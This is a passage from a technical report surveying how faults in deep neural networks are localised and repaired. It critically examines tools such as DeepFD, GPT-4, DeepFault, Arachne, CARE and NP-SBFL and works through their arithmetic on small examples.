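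False alarms were also common. UMLAUT advised adding a softmax function to the last layer in 31 of the 33 programs, but in 61% of those cases the layer already had one. DeepDiagnosis gave the same advice for 19 of 28 programs, and it was redundant in 54% of them. The researchers removed these messages before scoring, so the published precision of both tools is higher than a developer would see in practice.

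### Why one failure can have several correct fixes

A tool can score low without being wrong, because some faults can be fixed in more than one place. Suppose a news classifier with three categories has a last layer that outputs the raw values 2, −1 and 0.5, and the second category is correct. The usual loss, −ln p, needs a probability, so it cannot use −1. The developer can add softmax to the last layer, which turns the −1 into 0.37 / (7.39 + 0.37 + 1.65), or about 0.04. The loss is then about 3.2, and training can proceed. The developer can instead leave the layer unchanged and switch to a version of the loss that applies softmax itself. Both fixes do the same arithmetic and produce the same trained network, so the fault can be attributed to either the activation function or the loss function.

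In one benchmark program, which sorts Reuters news stories by topic, an injected fault changes the activation function and cuts accuracy from 82% to 39%. Neuralint reports that the loss function is wrong. The reference fix restores the activation function, so Neuralint's recall and precision measured against it are both 0.

To find out whether such answers might also be right, Humbatova and colleagues used neutrality analysis, a search for different programs that perform equally well. It works as follows:

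1. Start from the faulty program and change one hyperparameter at a time, for instance by doubling the number of epochs or swapping the loss function.
2. Train each variant ten times and average its accuracy, because training is partly random.
3. Keep the variants that do at least as well as the program they came from, and repeat the process on the best five.
4. Count any variant that does at least as well as the reference fix as another correct fix.
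5. Stop after 48 hours, or earlier if no variants are left.

For the Reuters program the search found 55 alternative fixes. Neuralint's recall and precision both rise to 1, which means that at least one of these fixes changes only the loss function. Over all 33 programs, DeepFD's recall rises from 0.33 to 0.55 and Neuralint's from 0.19 to 0.36. (The abstract gives DeepFD's final precision as 0.37, but that is the average for real faults. For the whole benchmark it is 0.32.)

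The new scores are fairer, though probably somewhat generous. The scoring compares each answer with the correct fix it most resembles, so a tool has more chances to be right when there are more fixes. One fault in a digit classifier has 291 alternative fixes, and a random guess might well match one of them. Scoring random guesses would show how much of the improvement is luck. The scores may also be too low for some faults, since the search found no alternative fixes for 11 of the 33, perhaps because time ran out. The test of equivalence is also narrow, because it compares only average performance and not which inputs each network fails on.

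### Language models as debuggers

*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, by the same five researchers, adds GPT-4 to the comparison and tests it on 22 of the 33 faults. The prompt contained the program, usually a description of its task and dataset, and a general hint that the design or the hyperparameters might be wrong. The researchers sent the prompt ten times for each program, and one researcher matched GPT-4's answers to fault types by hand.

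| Tool | Recall, reference fix only | Recall, all correct fixes | Precision, all correct fixes | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 278 |
| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 9 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 41 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 15 |

GPT-4 clearly did best, but its average recall overstates how well it did on real faults. It found all 13 injected faults. On the nine real ones, its recall was 0.62 and its precision 0.42 when measured against the reference fix, and 0.79 and 0.51 when all correct fixes were counted.

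Part of GPT-4's high recall comes from its long answers. It gave an average of 6.5 suggestions per program, only 58% of which named an identifiable fault type. In the answers the paper lists for the injected faults, GPT-4 suggested changing the number of epochs for 11 of the 13 programs, although that was the injected fault in only one. This is standard advice for any network that performs badly, and a developer still has to work out whether it applies. However, GPT-4 also had higher precision than the specialised tools, so its lead isn't due only to the length of its answers.

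Training-data leakage is harder to rule out. The real faults come from Stack Overflow, so GPT-4's training data may have included both the questions and the accepted answers. The injected faults cannot have been in that data, as the researchers point out, but the original programs perform well-known exercises, such as classifying MNIST digits or Reuters stories, and the data probably included many correct programs for them. GPT-4 may have found the injected faults by detecting differences from the usual solution. That would be useful for common tasks, and it would also explain why the model did worse on real programs, which have no usual solution.

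### Repairing the program

AutoTrainer is the main repair tool from software engineering. It continues training a poorly performing network and checks for five problems: vanishing gradients, exploding gradients, oscillating loss, slow convergence, and "dying ReLU", in which many neurons output 0 for every input and stop learning. For each problem, it has an ordered list of remedies, such as changing the activation function or lowering the learning rate. It applies one, trains a little longer, and tries the next if the problem persists. Because it never restarts training, it may fail to repair damage from early in training.

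Machine learning researchers treat the same task as hyperparameter optimisation, a search for settings that give good results, without diagnosing what was wrong with the old ones. Random search tries settings at random. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of how the settings affect accuracy and uses it to choose what to try next. It balances promising regions against unexplored ones. HEBO and BOHB are advanced versions of Bayesian optimisation.

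The researchers compared all of these with three GPT models on 30 faults. They guided the searches with one part of the test data and measured the final result on another. The score is the share of the lost performance that a repair recovers:

improvement rate = (repaired − faulty) / (reference fix − faulty)

The Reuters program with the wrong activation function has an accuracy of 0.39 before repair and 0.82 with the reference fix. Random search raises accuracy to 0.67 on average, an improvement rate of 0.65, meaning it achieves 65% of the reference fix's gain. GPT-4 raises accuracy to 0.81, a rate of 0.98. AutoTrainer lowers it to 0.23, a rate of −0.37.

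With a search budget of 20 times the original training time, the median improvement rate was 0.55 for random search and for HEBO, 0.45 for BOHB and 0.18 for AutoTrainer. It was 0.95 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4T reached 1.0, which means their typical repair was as good as the reference fix. HEBO and BOHB, which use Bayesian optimisation, may have done no better than random search because the programs had 15 settings on average, compared with six in the studies that introduced the two methods. With a budget of 50 times the original training time, HEBO did slightly better than random search.

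Successful repairs by random search, HEBO and BOHB changed about 80% to 90% of the hyperparameters, so the developer got a better network but little idea of what had been wrong. The standard remedy in ordinary program repair is to undo each change in turn and keep only those that matter. Doing this for a neural network would require several training runs per change, and the researchers know of no work that has tried it.

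GPT-4's repairs have the same average error (0.032) and standard deviation (0.001) for all eight faults in a network that estimates gaze direction, and the seven Reuters faults show the same pattern. The researchers very likely scored one set of ten answers against every fault in a program, because separate sets would rarely agree so closely. The prompt asked for good settings without describing the fault. An early trial that identified the faulty settings gave much the same results, which bears on whether repair needs localisation at all. GPT-4 was therefore writing a good configuration for a familiar task, and the 21 injected faults test it on only four such tasks.

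The nine real faults are more varied, and GPT-4 did badly on some of them. In one program, the reference fix, taken from Stack Overflow, raised accuracy only from 28% to 35%. GPT-4 reached 34%, while random search reached 57%. In another program, which predicts a number, random search cut the error from 7.20 to 0.91, but GPT-4 cut it only to 4.16. In a third, no method got above 13% accuracy, although the reference fix reaches 99%. That fix also changes how the program prepares its data, which none of the methods could do.

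The newest model in these results is GPT-4T, which dates from 2023 and is far behind the language models of 2026. The study also gave each model a single prompt, whereas a current coding agent can run the training program, inspect the loss and test its own fix. Newer research gives models more information. *CRANE-LLM* (2026) uses information from the running program to help them predict and diagnose crashes in machine learning notebooks, and *DeepGroundRepair* (2026) draws on library documentation and the shapes of arrays. GPT-4's scores are therefore best treated as a low estimate of how well current language models can handle such faults.

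### New programs and larger networks

Many of the real faults in these benchmarks come from toy programs with small or randomly generated datasets. Most of the tools work only on programs written with the Keras library, and those that monitor training handle only networks whose layers form a simple chain. All four crashed on the gaze network, which has a more complex structure and a custom loss function.

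Tools that learn from past faults can also be much less accurate on programs that were not in their training data. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, measured this on 5,542 training runs of 38 programs with injected faults. Jahan trained a simple classifier to identify which of four types of fault a run had, based on its first five epochs. The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each type) was 0.469 when runs of the same program appeared in both the training and the test data, but only 0.279 when the test programs were new. Guessing would give 0.25.

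The classifier had largely learned to recognise programs. The same measurements were enough to identify which of the 38 programs a run came from 62% of the time. In a version with six fault types, Jahan shuffled the fault labels within each program, which removed any link between the measurements and the faults. Accuracy fell only from 0.47 to 0.41, because a classifier that recognises a program can still guess that program's most common fault. Jahan used logistic regression, a simpler method than DeepFD's, so the result does not show how accurate DeepFD itself is on new programs. But with the features of DEFault, a later tool of the same type, the gap was 0.34 for DEFault's own method and only 0.09 for logistic regression.

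Cruder symptoms were much easier to detect in unfamiliar programs. A classifier could identify runs with exploding loss almost perfectly, and 96% of these runs exploded in the first epoch. A warning that training has become unstable is therefore more trustworthy than a diagnosis of the cause. Larger collections of labelled training runs may improve diagnosis. *Deep4ge* (2026) provides 14,227 runs, but it too consists of injected faults in programs from Stack Overflow.

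Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, can fail without the symptoms that older tools look for. Jahan and colleagues describe a case from the Diffusers library for image generation. A function merged three layers into one to save time but left the originals in place. When developers then fine-tuned the model, training it further on new data, they adjusted the original layers, which no longer affected the output. The model's behaviour therefore did not change, even though the program ran to the end and every number was valid.

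Their tool, DEFault++, measures each component of a transformer separately during training. It first detects whether there is a fault, then identifies the component responsible, and then the root cause from 45 possibilities. On 5,556 runs of seven models, its F1 score for detecting faults, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.826 and 0.909. Because the faults were injected into a small number of models, the scores may partly reflect familiarity with the models, as in Jahan's experiment. A trial with 21 developers gives more direct evidence that the diagnoses are useful. The developers chose the right repair 57.1% of the time without help and 83.3% with DEFault++.

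## Finding the neurons and weights behind a failure

If the training program is sound or unavailable, the engineer has to search the trained network for the fault. Engineers usually select the few neurons or weights with the highest suspiciousness scores. You and colleagues describe methods that compute these scores from spectrum analysis, gradients, causal analysis or small perturbations of the model. Changing a few neurons should disturb the network less than retraining a whole layer. But this helps only if the scores identify the right neurons, and the methods use different criteria for what makes a neuron suspicious.

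### Spectrum-based scores

Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, adapt spectrum-based localisation from lines of code to neurons. In place of "the test runs this line" they put "this neuron is active", meaning that its activation is above a threshold chosen in advance. For each neuron in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, DeepFault counts:

- AF, the failing inputs on which the neuron is active
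- AP, the passing inputs on which it is active
- NF, the failing inputs on which it is inactive
- NP, the passing inputs on which it is inactive

One of three formulas from ordinary debugging then turns these counts into a score:

Tarantula = [AF / (AF + NF)] / [AF / (AF + NF) + AP / (AP + NP)]

Ochiai = AF / √((AF + NF) × (AF + AP))

D* = AF³ / (AP + NF)

The star in D* stands for the exponent, which Eniser and colleagues set to 3. Suppose the digit classifier fails on 20 images and passes on 180, and consider three of its neurons:

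| Neuron | Active on failing | Active on passing | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 30 of 180 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 182 |
| B | 20 of 20 | 180 of 180 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 44 |
| C | 1 of 20 | 0 of 180 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Neuron B is active on every image, whether or not the network fails, so it explains little, and all three formulas rank it below A. Their scores for C differ. C is active on only one image, which is a failure. Tarantula gives it the highest possible score because the formula compares only how often a neuron is active in failures and in successes, as rates. Ochiai and D* give C a lower score because it is inactive in the other 19 failures. Tarantula may therefore give an engineer a list of neurons that rarely fire.

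Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, tried another formula, Barinel, which equals AF / (AF + AP). Their DeepFault results with Barinel match those with Tarantula to the last digit because, on a fixed test set, both scores depend only on the ratio of AP to AF and so always rank the neurons in the same order. Their agreement is therefore no extra evidence that the neurons are faulty.

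DeepFault sorts the neurons by score and keeps the top k. Eniser and colleagues see little value in looking for a single defective neuron, since every output depends on many neurons. If two neurons tie, DeepFault prefers the one closer to the output, on the grounds that deeper layers learn more meaningful features. The method takes little compute because the engineer only has to run the test set once and count.

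### The activation threshold

The choice of activation threshold can determine which neuron ranks as most suspicious. Suppose neuron B's activation is above 0 on every image but above 2 on only 18 failing and 9 passing images, while neuron A's is above 2 whenever it is above 0. Raising the threshold from 0 to 2 leaves A's Ochiai score at 0.58 but raises B's from 0.32 to 0.77, making B the most suspicious neuron.

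Hashemifar and colleagues use a threshold of 0, which is natural for ReLU because ReLU outputs exactly 0 when it is off. However, this threshold treats an activation of 0.01 like one of 10. With sigmoid, whose output is always above 0, it would make every neuron look like B.

All of these formulas also assume that a neuron responsible for a failure is active during it. But a neuron that should respond to the open top of a 4 may cause a failure by staying inactive. If it is active on 2 failing and 100 passing images, its Ochiai score is 0.04, near the bottom of the list. Lowering the threshold might reveal that the neuron responds weakly, but the formulas would still not count inactivity as evidence of a fault.

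### Neurons that correlate with failure without causing it

A healthy neuron can also score high because it responds to what the failing images show. Suppose all 20 failures are 4s, and the 180 passing images include 18 of each digit. A healthy neuron that responds to every 4 is active on all 20 failures and on 18 passing images. Its Tarantula score is 0.91 and its Ochiai score is 0.73, both higher than A's. Comparing the failing 4s only with passing 4s lowers the Tarantula score to 0.50, as it should. The Ochiai score stays at 0.73 because its formula does not use NP, so the engineer has to compare that score with those of other neurons that are always active on 4s.

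Even a comparison within one class cannot distinguish two neurons that always fire together. Suppose neurons A and D both respond to closed tops and are active on exactly the same images, so every spectrum formula gives them the same score. On one failing image, the network's score for "9" is 3.0, of which D contributes 1.2, and its score for "4" is 2.3. Setting D to 0 lowers the score for "9" to 1.8, and the network correctly answers "4". Setting A to 0 changes neither score, which shows that A is correlated with the failure but does not cause it, as D does.

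Eniser and colleagues go beyond counting by altering images that the network classifies correctly. They change the pixels slightly, in the direction that on average raises the activations of the suspicious neurons. If the network then misclassifies the altered images, they conclude that those neurons are partly responsible. This is weak evidence, because changing the pixels also affects many other neurons. For example, strengthening the loop in a 4 to raise A would also raise D, and D would cause the failure.

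### Arachne: gradient and forward impact

Arachne scores each weight by combining the gradient of the loss on the failing inputs with the weight's forward impact, which measures how much the weight contributes to the output. It uses these values instead of counts of active neurons.

In the first version, Sohn and colleagues considered only the weights into the output layer. They kept the weights with the largest gradients on the failing inputs, and calculated each one's forward impact as the weight times the activation it multiplies. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, a revised version of the paper, extend the method to other layers and bring in the passing set. For a weight wᵢⱼ from neuron i to neuron j, the forward impact becomes

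forward impact = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₗ aₗwₗⱼ) × ∂O/∂aⱼ

Here aᵢ is the average activation of neuron i, and the fraction is the weight's share of the total input to neuron j. The last factor is the rate at which the network's output O changes with neuron j's activation.

In the example from the start of the report, the classifier gives an image of a 4 a probability of 0.6 of being a "9". The hidden activation was 2, so the gradient for the weight to "9" was 1.2. If that weight is 0.5, it contributes 1.0 to the score for "9". If all contributions to that score add up to 4, the weight's share is 0.25. O is the score itself here, so the last factor is 1 and the forward impact is 0.25.

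The localisation then runs as follows:

1. Draw as many passing inputs at random as there are failing ones.
2. Compute the size of the gradient and the forward impact of every weight, once on the failing inputs and once on the passing ones.
3. Divide each failing value by 1 plus the passing value, so that weights which matter mainly to the failures score higher.
4. Keep the Pareto front, the weights that no other weight beats on both scores.

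Suppose four weights have gradient and impact scores of (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.5), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.4). The fourth is excluded because it scores lower than the second on both measures. The other three form the front, since no weight beats any of them on both. The engineer does not have to set a cut-off or decide how to trade gradient against impact. In three image classifiers, the front held 7.6, 11.6 and 14.3 weights on average. The 7.6 average is for a clothing-image classifier with about 79,000 weights.

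Sohn and colleagues use both quantities because they suspect that weights with a large gradient often have little forward impact, so that a repair has to change them drastically, with side effects on other inputs. The Pareto front reduces this problem but does not remove it. The weight with the largest gradient is always on the front, even if its forward impact is close to zero, because no other weight can beat it on both scores.

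The passing inputs also have limited influence on the score. Adding 1 to the denominator avoids division by zero, but it means that a weight with an impact of 0.25 on both sets still scores 0.20, compared with 0.25 for a weight that has no impact on the passing set. With gradients of 0.02, the difference is only 2%. The gradient itself gives some protection, because it is small on images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence.

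A weight's share of the total Σₗ aₗwₗⱼ can also mislead, because weights can be negative and large contributions may nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 3.0 from one weight and −2.9 from another, the first has a share of 30, which reflects the small total of 0.1 more than the weight's importance.

Later methods reuse the same pair of scores. *FairFLRep* (2025) applies them to unfair decisions, and searches only the last layer's weights to keep the search small. *RepTran* (2026) works on the feed-forward layers of transformers, and combines Arachne's score with a neuron score, which picks out neurons whose activations vary by different amounts on inputs the model gets right and inputs it gets wrong. The neuron score needs only one forward pass per input, which matters in a large model.

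### CARE: holding a neuron at a fixed value

The most direct way to find out whether a neuron causes a failure is to change it and see what happens. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, do this with CARE. It works on any misbehaviour that an engineer can express as a number y:

- For unfairness, y is the difference between the network's scores for two people who differ only in a protected attribute.
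- For a backdoor, y is the score of the attacker's chosen class. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a network, for instance that any image with a small white square in the corner belongs to that class.
- For a safety property, y is the score of the desired output. This measures good behaviour, so presumably the suspicious neurons are those that lower it.

CARE holds one hidden neuron at a value β, whatever the earlier layers compute, and lets the rest of the network run as usual on a sample of inputs. The average misbehaviour is the neuron's causal attribution:

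attribution = E[y | do(x = β)]

E stands for the average, x is the neuron's activation, and "do" marks an intervention. Without "do", E[y | x = β] would be the average of y over the inputs on which the neuron happens to have the value β. The two averages can differ widely. In the earlier example, the network fails unusually often on images where A is active, but forcing A to be active on other images would change nothing. Forcing D to be active would raise the score for "9".

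Researchers usually measure the causal effect of something that is either present or absent, such as a medical treatment, as a difference, E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]. A neuron can take any value in a range, so Sun and colleagues drop the subtraction. A neuron's influence therefore shows in how its attribution changes with β, not in the size of any single attribution. If a network's average unfairness is 0.06, even a neuron with no influence will have an attribution of 0.06 at every β.

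CARE was tested on a network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and that treats men and women slightly differently. Using 12,400 samples, CARE analysed all 139 of the network's neurons in 120 seconds. Only a few stood out, including the eleventh neuron in the third hidden layer and the third neuron in the fifth. CARE still selected 13, because it always takes the top 10%. The fixed share is convenient for the later repair, but most of the 13 neurons may have had little to do with the unfairness.

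A neuron's gradient gives the exact effect of a very small change in its value, which is itself an intervention. Sun and colleagues are therefore not quite right when they argue for interventions over gradients on the grounds that gradients rest on statistical correlation. A gradient would distinguish D from A, since A's would be zero. But gradients describe only small changes. Suppose a later neuron outputs ReLU(x − 3), and x is currently 1. The gradient is 0 because a slightly larger x still produces an output of 0, but holding x at 5 produces an output of 2. CARE can detect such an effect if it tries the right value of β, which is useful for finding backdoors that stay dormant on ordinary images.

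Interventions can also mislead. Many image networks contain pooling steps that pass on only the largest of several activations. If two neurons are equally active and feed the same pooling step, setting only one of them to 0 changes nothing, so neither looks responsible. Setting a neuron to a value β that it never takes in ordinary use, or never takes together with the other neurons' values, may also produce behaviour that no real input would.

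A neuron can also cause a failure without being at fault. The loop detector D makes the network misread closed 4s, but the network may need it to read 9s. Sun and colleagues say that CARE's localisation targets the misbehaviour without altering other behaviour, yet the attribution formula contains no term for correct behaviour. CARE considers accuracy only later, when it searches for new weights. Arachne's localisation is better designed in this respect because it uses a passing set, even if that set has little influence.

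The analysis time grows in proportion to the number of neurons, because each one needs its own set of runs. Analysing a traffic-sign network with 107,595 neurons would take about 26 hours at the speed of the census example. CARE took 80 seconds because Sun and colleagues analysed only the fully connected layers near the output. They reasoned that the earlier, convolutional layers mostly extract local features such as edges and textures. That is plausible, but CARE could not have found a fault in the layers it skipped.

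### NP-SBFL: faulty pathways

DeepFault, Arachne and CARE score neurons or weights one at a time, but a wrong answer usually develops over several layers. Hashemifar and colleagues therefore look for sequences of suspicious neurons running from the input towards the output. Their method, NP-SBFL, uses DeepFault's counts but includes only neurons that mattered to the decision.

The filter uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which HUDD also uses to distribute an output score backwards among the neurons. The relevances in each layer add up to that score. Unlike HUDD, NP-SBFL also counts negative weights, so a neuron can have negative relevance.

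NP-SBFL then takes these steps:

1. In each layer, find the smallest group of neurons whose relevances add up to more than 70% of the output score. These are the critical neurons for that input. If the score is 10 and the relevances are 4.5, 3, 1.5 and 1, the first two neurons are critical.
2. Over the whole test set, count how often each critical neuron is active or inactive on passing and failing inputs.
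3. Score the neurons with Tarantula, Ochiai or Barinel.
4. Keep the k highest-scoring neurons in each layer, and join them across layers into a suspicious path.

Working layer by layer keeps the search manageable. One of the digit networks has five hidden layers of 30 neurons each, so it has 30⁵, or about 24 million, paths with one neuron per layer. The relevance filter would also remove the example's neuron A, because A contributes nothing to the output.

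The last step is less convincing. Suppose one neuron in the second layer is active on ten of the failures, and one in the third layer is active on the other ten. Both may rank highest in their layers, and NP-SBFL would join them into a path, although no failing image activates both. Such a path lists one or more suspicious neurons per layer, but it may not show how any particular failure came about.

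Hashemifar and colleagues report a "fault detection rate" of 96.75% for NP-SBFL and 89.90% for DeepFault. None of the networks contained a known fault, so the rate does not measure how often the methods found one. It makes sense only as the share of failures in which the flagged neurons were active, which is close to circular because the researchers produced those failures by altering images to activate the same neurons. A high rate is also too easy to reach when a method flags many neurons. Every method scored above 99.9% with every formula when k was set to 10 in digit networks with only 20 to 30 neurons per layer.

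Altered images from NP-SBFL's best version fool the network much more often than DeepFault's, but they are also changed more. On the digits, the total change to the pixels was 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. A simpler version of NP-SBFL gives a fairer comparison, because on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it used the same step size and distance limit as DeepFault. With Tarantula scores, its images fooled two of the three networks more often than DeepFault's and the third less often. Paths may be an improvement on single neurons, but the evidence is modest.

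NP-SBFL and DeepFault flag many of the same neurons in fully connected networks, but they overlap much less in convolutional networks. Hashemifar and colleagues take this smaller overlap as a sign that NP-SBFL finds neurons with more influence on the errors. However, disagreement between the methods doesn't show which is right, and part of it may come from the formulas they used. The comparison paired NP-SBFL with Tarantula and DeepFault with Ochiai, and these formulas pick different neurons in convolutional networks even when both are used with NP-SBFL.

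### Weight, neuron, filter, layer or path

The choice of unit limits what a method can find. Weights are the most precise unit because repairs ultimately change weights, though even LeNet5 has about 60,000 of them. Neurons are far fewer, but a suspicious neuron may have hundreds of incoming weights, and ranking neurons does not identify which of those weights are wrong. CARE passes all the weights of its chosen neurons to the repair stage.

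Neurons in a convolutional layer are hard to repair individually because they share weights. The layer slides a filter, a small grid of weights, across the image. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights for each input channel, and on a 28 × 28 image it produces 676 activations if it stays within the edges. If one activation looks suspicious, an engineer cannot correct only that one, since any change to the filter affects all 676. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* narrows the search in stages, from a layer to suspicious activations and then to single weights inside a filter, though it needs a clean version of the network for comparison.

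Larger units suit some networks better. Hashemifar and colleagues describe ArchRepair as repairing whole blocks of a network. NP-SBFL does not support recurrent networks, which process sequences. For these, PAFL represents the network as a set of states and scores short runs of transitions between them.

Researchers also disagree about where in the network to look. Eniser and colleagues leave out the output layer because its neurons only combine the previous layer's outputs. The first version of Arachne searches only the weights into that layer. Sun and colleagues object to this limit because the cause may lie in an earlier layer, and they object to methods that repair one layer at a time because a fault may extend over several. Each restriction reduces the computation the search needs, but it also means the method will miss some faults. If the cause lies elsewhere, a method that searches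 only the last layer will still return suspects from that layer, and the engineer won't be able to tell from the ranking that they are the wrong ones.

All four methods in the table need access to the inside of the network.

| Method | Unit | Inputs needed | Cost of localisation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFault | Neuron | Failing and passing inputs, an activation threshold | One forward pass per input | Measures correlation, and the threshold can reverse the ranking |
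| Arachne | Weight | Failing inputs, an equal sample of passing ones, a loss function | Forward and backward passes over both sets | Gradients describe only small changes, and passing inputs have little influence on the scores |
| CARE | Neuron | A numerical measure of the misbehaviour, sample inputs, values at which to hold each neuron | A separate set of forward passes for every neuron | Can miss neurons that back each other up, and ignores correct behaviour |
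| NP-SBFL | Path of neurons | Failing and passing inputs, thresholds for activation and relevance | A forward pass and a backward relevance pass per input | Joins suspicious neurons without checking that they act together |

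## Changing the model so that the failure stops

Localisation identifies weights that may be causing the failure, but it doesn't provide new values for them. Good values are hard to find because nearly every weight also contributes to correct answers.

Suppose the digit classifier's last hidden layer has only two neurons, and consider only the classes "4" and "9". An image's margin is its score for "4" minus its score for "9", so the network reads an image with a positive margin as a 4 and one with a negative margin as a 9. If a₁ and a₂ are the two activations, and d₁ and d₂ are each neuron's weight to "4" minus its weight to "9", then

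margin = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂, with d = (−0.3, 0.2)

A 4 with a closed top has activations (2, 1) and a margin of −0.4, so the network misreads it as a 9. A 9 has activations (3, 1) and a margin of −0.7, so the network reads it correctly. The engineer wants a margin of at least 0.1 for the 4 and at most −0.1 for the 9, so that neither image is on the boundary.

Changing d₁ alone cannot repair the network. Raising it seems the obvious choice because it multiplies the larger activation, and adding 0.25 brings the 4's margin to exactly 0.1. But this also raises the 9's margin by 0.75, to 0.05, so the network misclassifies the 9 as a 4. The 4 requires an increase of at least 0.25, while the 9 allows at most 0.2. Repair methods differ in how many weights they change and in how they protect images like the 9.

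### Retraining on better data

Retraining changes the model the most, because gradient descent adjusts every weight. You et al. consider it suitable when the training data lacked some kind of example or when the network never learned one properly. For example, if the training images include hardly any closed 4s, adding more addresses the cause of the failure.

Retraining the model is not always possible because the original data may be private or lost, as Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) note in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. They say that SqueezeNet, a fairly small image classifier with 727,626 parameters, takes days or weeks to train. Retraining can also introduce new failures anywhere in the network's behaviour.

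Fine-tuning takes less computation because it continues from the old weights and uses only a small set of new examples, but the network may lose what it learned from the larger set. In the two-neuron example, each gradient step on the 4 alone changes d₁ and d₂ in proportion to the activations 2 and 1. By the time the 4's margin reaches 0.1, the changes are (+0.2, +0.1), and the 9's margin has risen to 0, a tie. Training on both images avoids this but takes many more steps, because the two images change d₁ in opposite directions.

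Most retraining methods differ mainly in where the new images come from. HUDD selects real images that resemble the failures, while DeepRepair generates images that resemble them. You et al. describe two other methods. FSGMix uses a few failures to estimate which distortions cause errors, then adds two altered copies of every training image. HybridRepair finds which kinds of image are scarce in the training data and selects new images of those kinds for people to label.

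Apricot repairs a network without new images. It trains extra networks on different parts of the training set, then moves the faulty network's weights towards those of the extra networks that classify a failing image correctly and away from those of the networks that misclassify it. Editable Training requires more planning, because the developer must train the original network with an objective that makes later corrections easier.

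Some failures come from bad training data, such as images with wrong labels. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues identify the training examples that caused a failure and erase their influence from the network. They adapt the mathematics of continual learning, in which a network learns from successive batches of data, to remove information instead of adding it. Erasing bad data is a better choice than adding examples if few labels are wrong and the engineer still has the training data.

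### Searching for new values of a few weights

Arachne leaves nearly all the network alone. Once it has selected its suspicious weights, it looks for new values by differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of candidate solutions. Sohn and colleagues set it up as follows:

1. Create 100 candidates, each a list of new values for the selected weights. Draw the values from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of all the weights in the same layer.
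2. For each candidate, pick three others at random and form a trial value v = x₁ + F(x₂ − x₃) for each weight, where F is a random number between 0.5 and 1. Use the trial value for about 70% of the weights and keep the candidate's own value for the rest.
3. Put the trial in the candidate's place if its fitness is at least as high.
4. Stop after 100 generations, or earlier if the best candidate has not changed for ten.

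Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and F is 0.75. The trial value is 0.2 + 0.75 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5. The steps shrink as the candidates become more alike. The method needs no gradient.

The fitness combines both sets of images:

fitness = (sum of scores on the passing set) + α × (sum of scores on the failing set)

An image scores 1 if the network classifies it correctly and 1 / (1 + loss) if not. An image with a probability of 0.3 for the correct class has a loss of 1.2 and scores 0.45, so the search can improve the score by raising that probability, even before the predicted class changes. Once the image is classified correctly, greater confidence doesn't raise the score.

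The factor α sets how heavily the search weights corrections against regressions. Sohn and colleagues normally set it to 10, so correcting the image above adds 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 to the fitness. Breaking a passing image subtracts only 0.44 if the network still gives the correct class a probability of 0.45. The search would therefore accept about 12 such regressions to correct one failure.

### What Arachne repaired

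In the main experiment, Sohn and colleagues targeted the three most frequent errors of each of five image classifiers, such as misclassifying one item of clothing as another. They used half of the test set for the repair and counted errors on the other half. Arachne removed an average of 61.3% of the targeted errors, while Apricot removed 10.2%. Each repair took 2 to 23 minutes with Arachne and 1.6 to 9.6 hours with Apricot.

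The setup of the comparison favors Arachne. Apricot is designed to improve overall accuracy, so the researchers had to modify it to target one error. They also cut its retraining from 20 epochs to five to save time. On one CIFAR-10 network with an overall accuracy of 76.38%, trying to repair the most frequent error with Apricot raised overall accuracy to 78.71%, while using Arachne lowered it to 74.35%.

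The 61.3% also seems to measure something weaker than the repair rate as this report defines it. An earlier experiment in the same paper has a rate of −0.08 for one traffic-sign error. A share of corrected images can't be negative, so the rate is probably the net fall in the number of errors of that type. If so, an image of a cat that the network used to classify as a dog would count as repaired even if the network now labelled it a frog.

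Much of the improvement may come from moving the boundary between two classes, as the patch to d₁ did. The most common error of a smaller CIFAR-10 network was classifying cats as dogs. With α at 10, Arachne raised accuracy on cats by 40 percentage points but lowered accuracy on dogs by 37. With α at 1, it corrected far fewer images and caused far fewer new errors. Sacrificing accuracy on one class for another makes sense only if one error, such as missing a pedestrian or reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign, matters much more than its opposite.

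Arachne did much worse on mixed failures. When Sohn and colleagues gave it a random tenth of the misclassified test images, it corrected only 8.7% to 13.0% of them, even though it used these same images for the repair. Over the whole CIFAR-10 test set, it corrected about 204 images and broke about 225. (The paper's text gives a break rate of 0.31% for this network, but only the 3.1% in its table fits the reported net loss of 14 correct images.) Sorting failures before repair matters at least as much for the search as for localisation.

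Which images change depends partly on the network's confidence. In *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues applied Arachne to nine combinations of network and error. Images that the network had confidently misclassified mostly stayed wrong, while the correct images that broke tended to be ones on which it had been unsure. A simple classifier could use this to predict which images would break (AUC 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing) and, less well, which would be repaired (0.77). They hope such predictions will save developers from running repairs that would fail. But they have so far trained and tested the classifier only on images from the same nine repairs, so it is unclear how well it would work on a new network.

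*NeuRecover* (2022), another search-based method, tries to limit the damage a repair causes by using versions of the network that the developer saved during training. It looks for images that the network once classified correctly but later got wrong, and for images that it once got wrong but later classified correctly. It compares the weights that affect each group to choose ones it can change with less risk to what the network gained in training. It then searches for new values with particle swarm optimisation, in which candidates move towards the best values found so far. Sohn and colleagues used the same search in their first version of Arachne.

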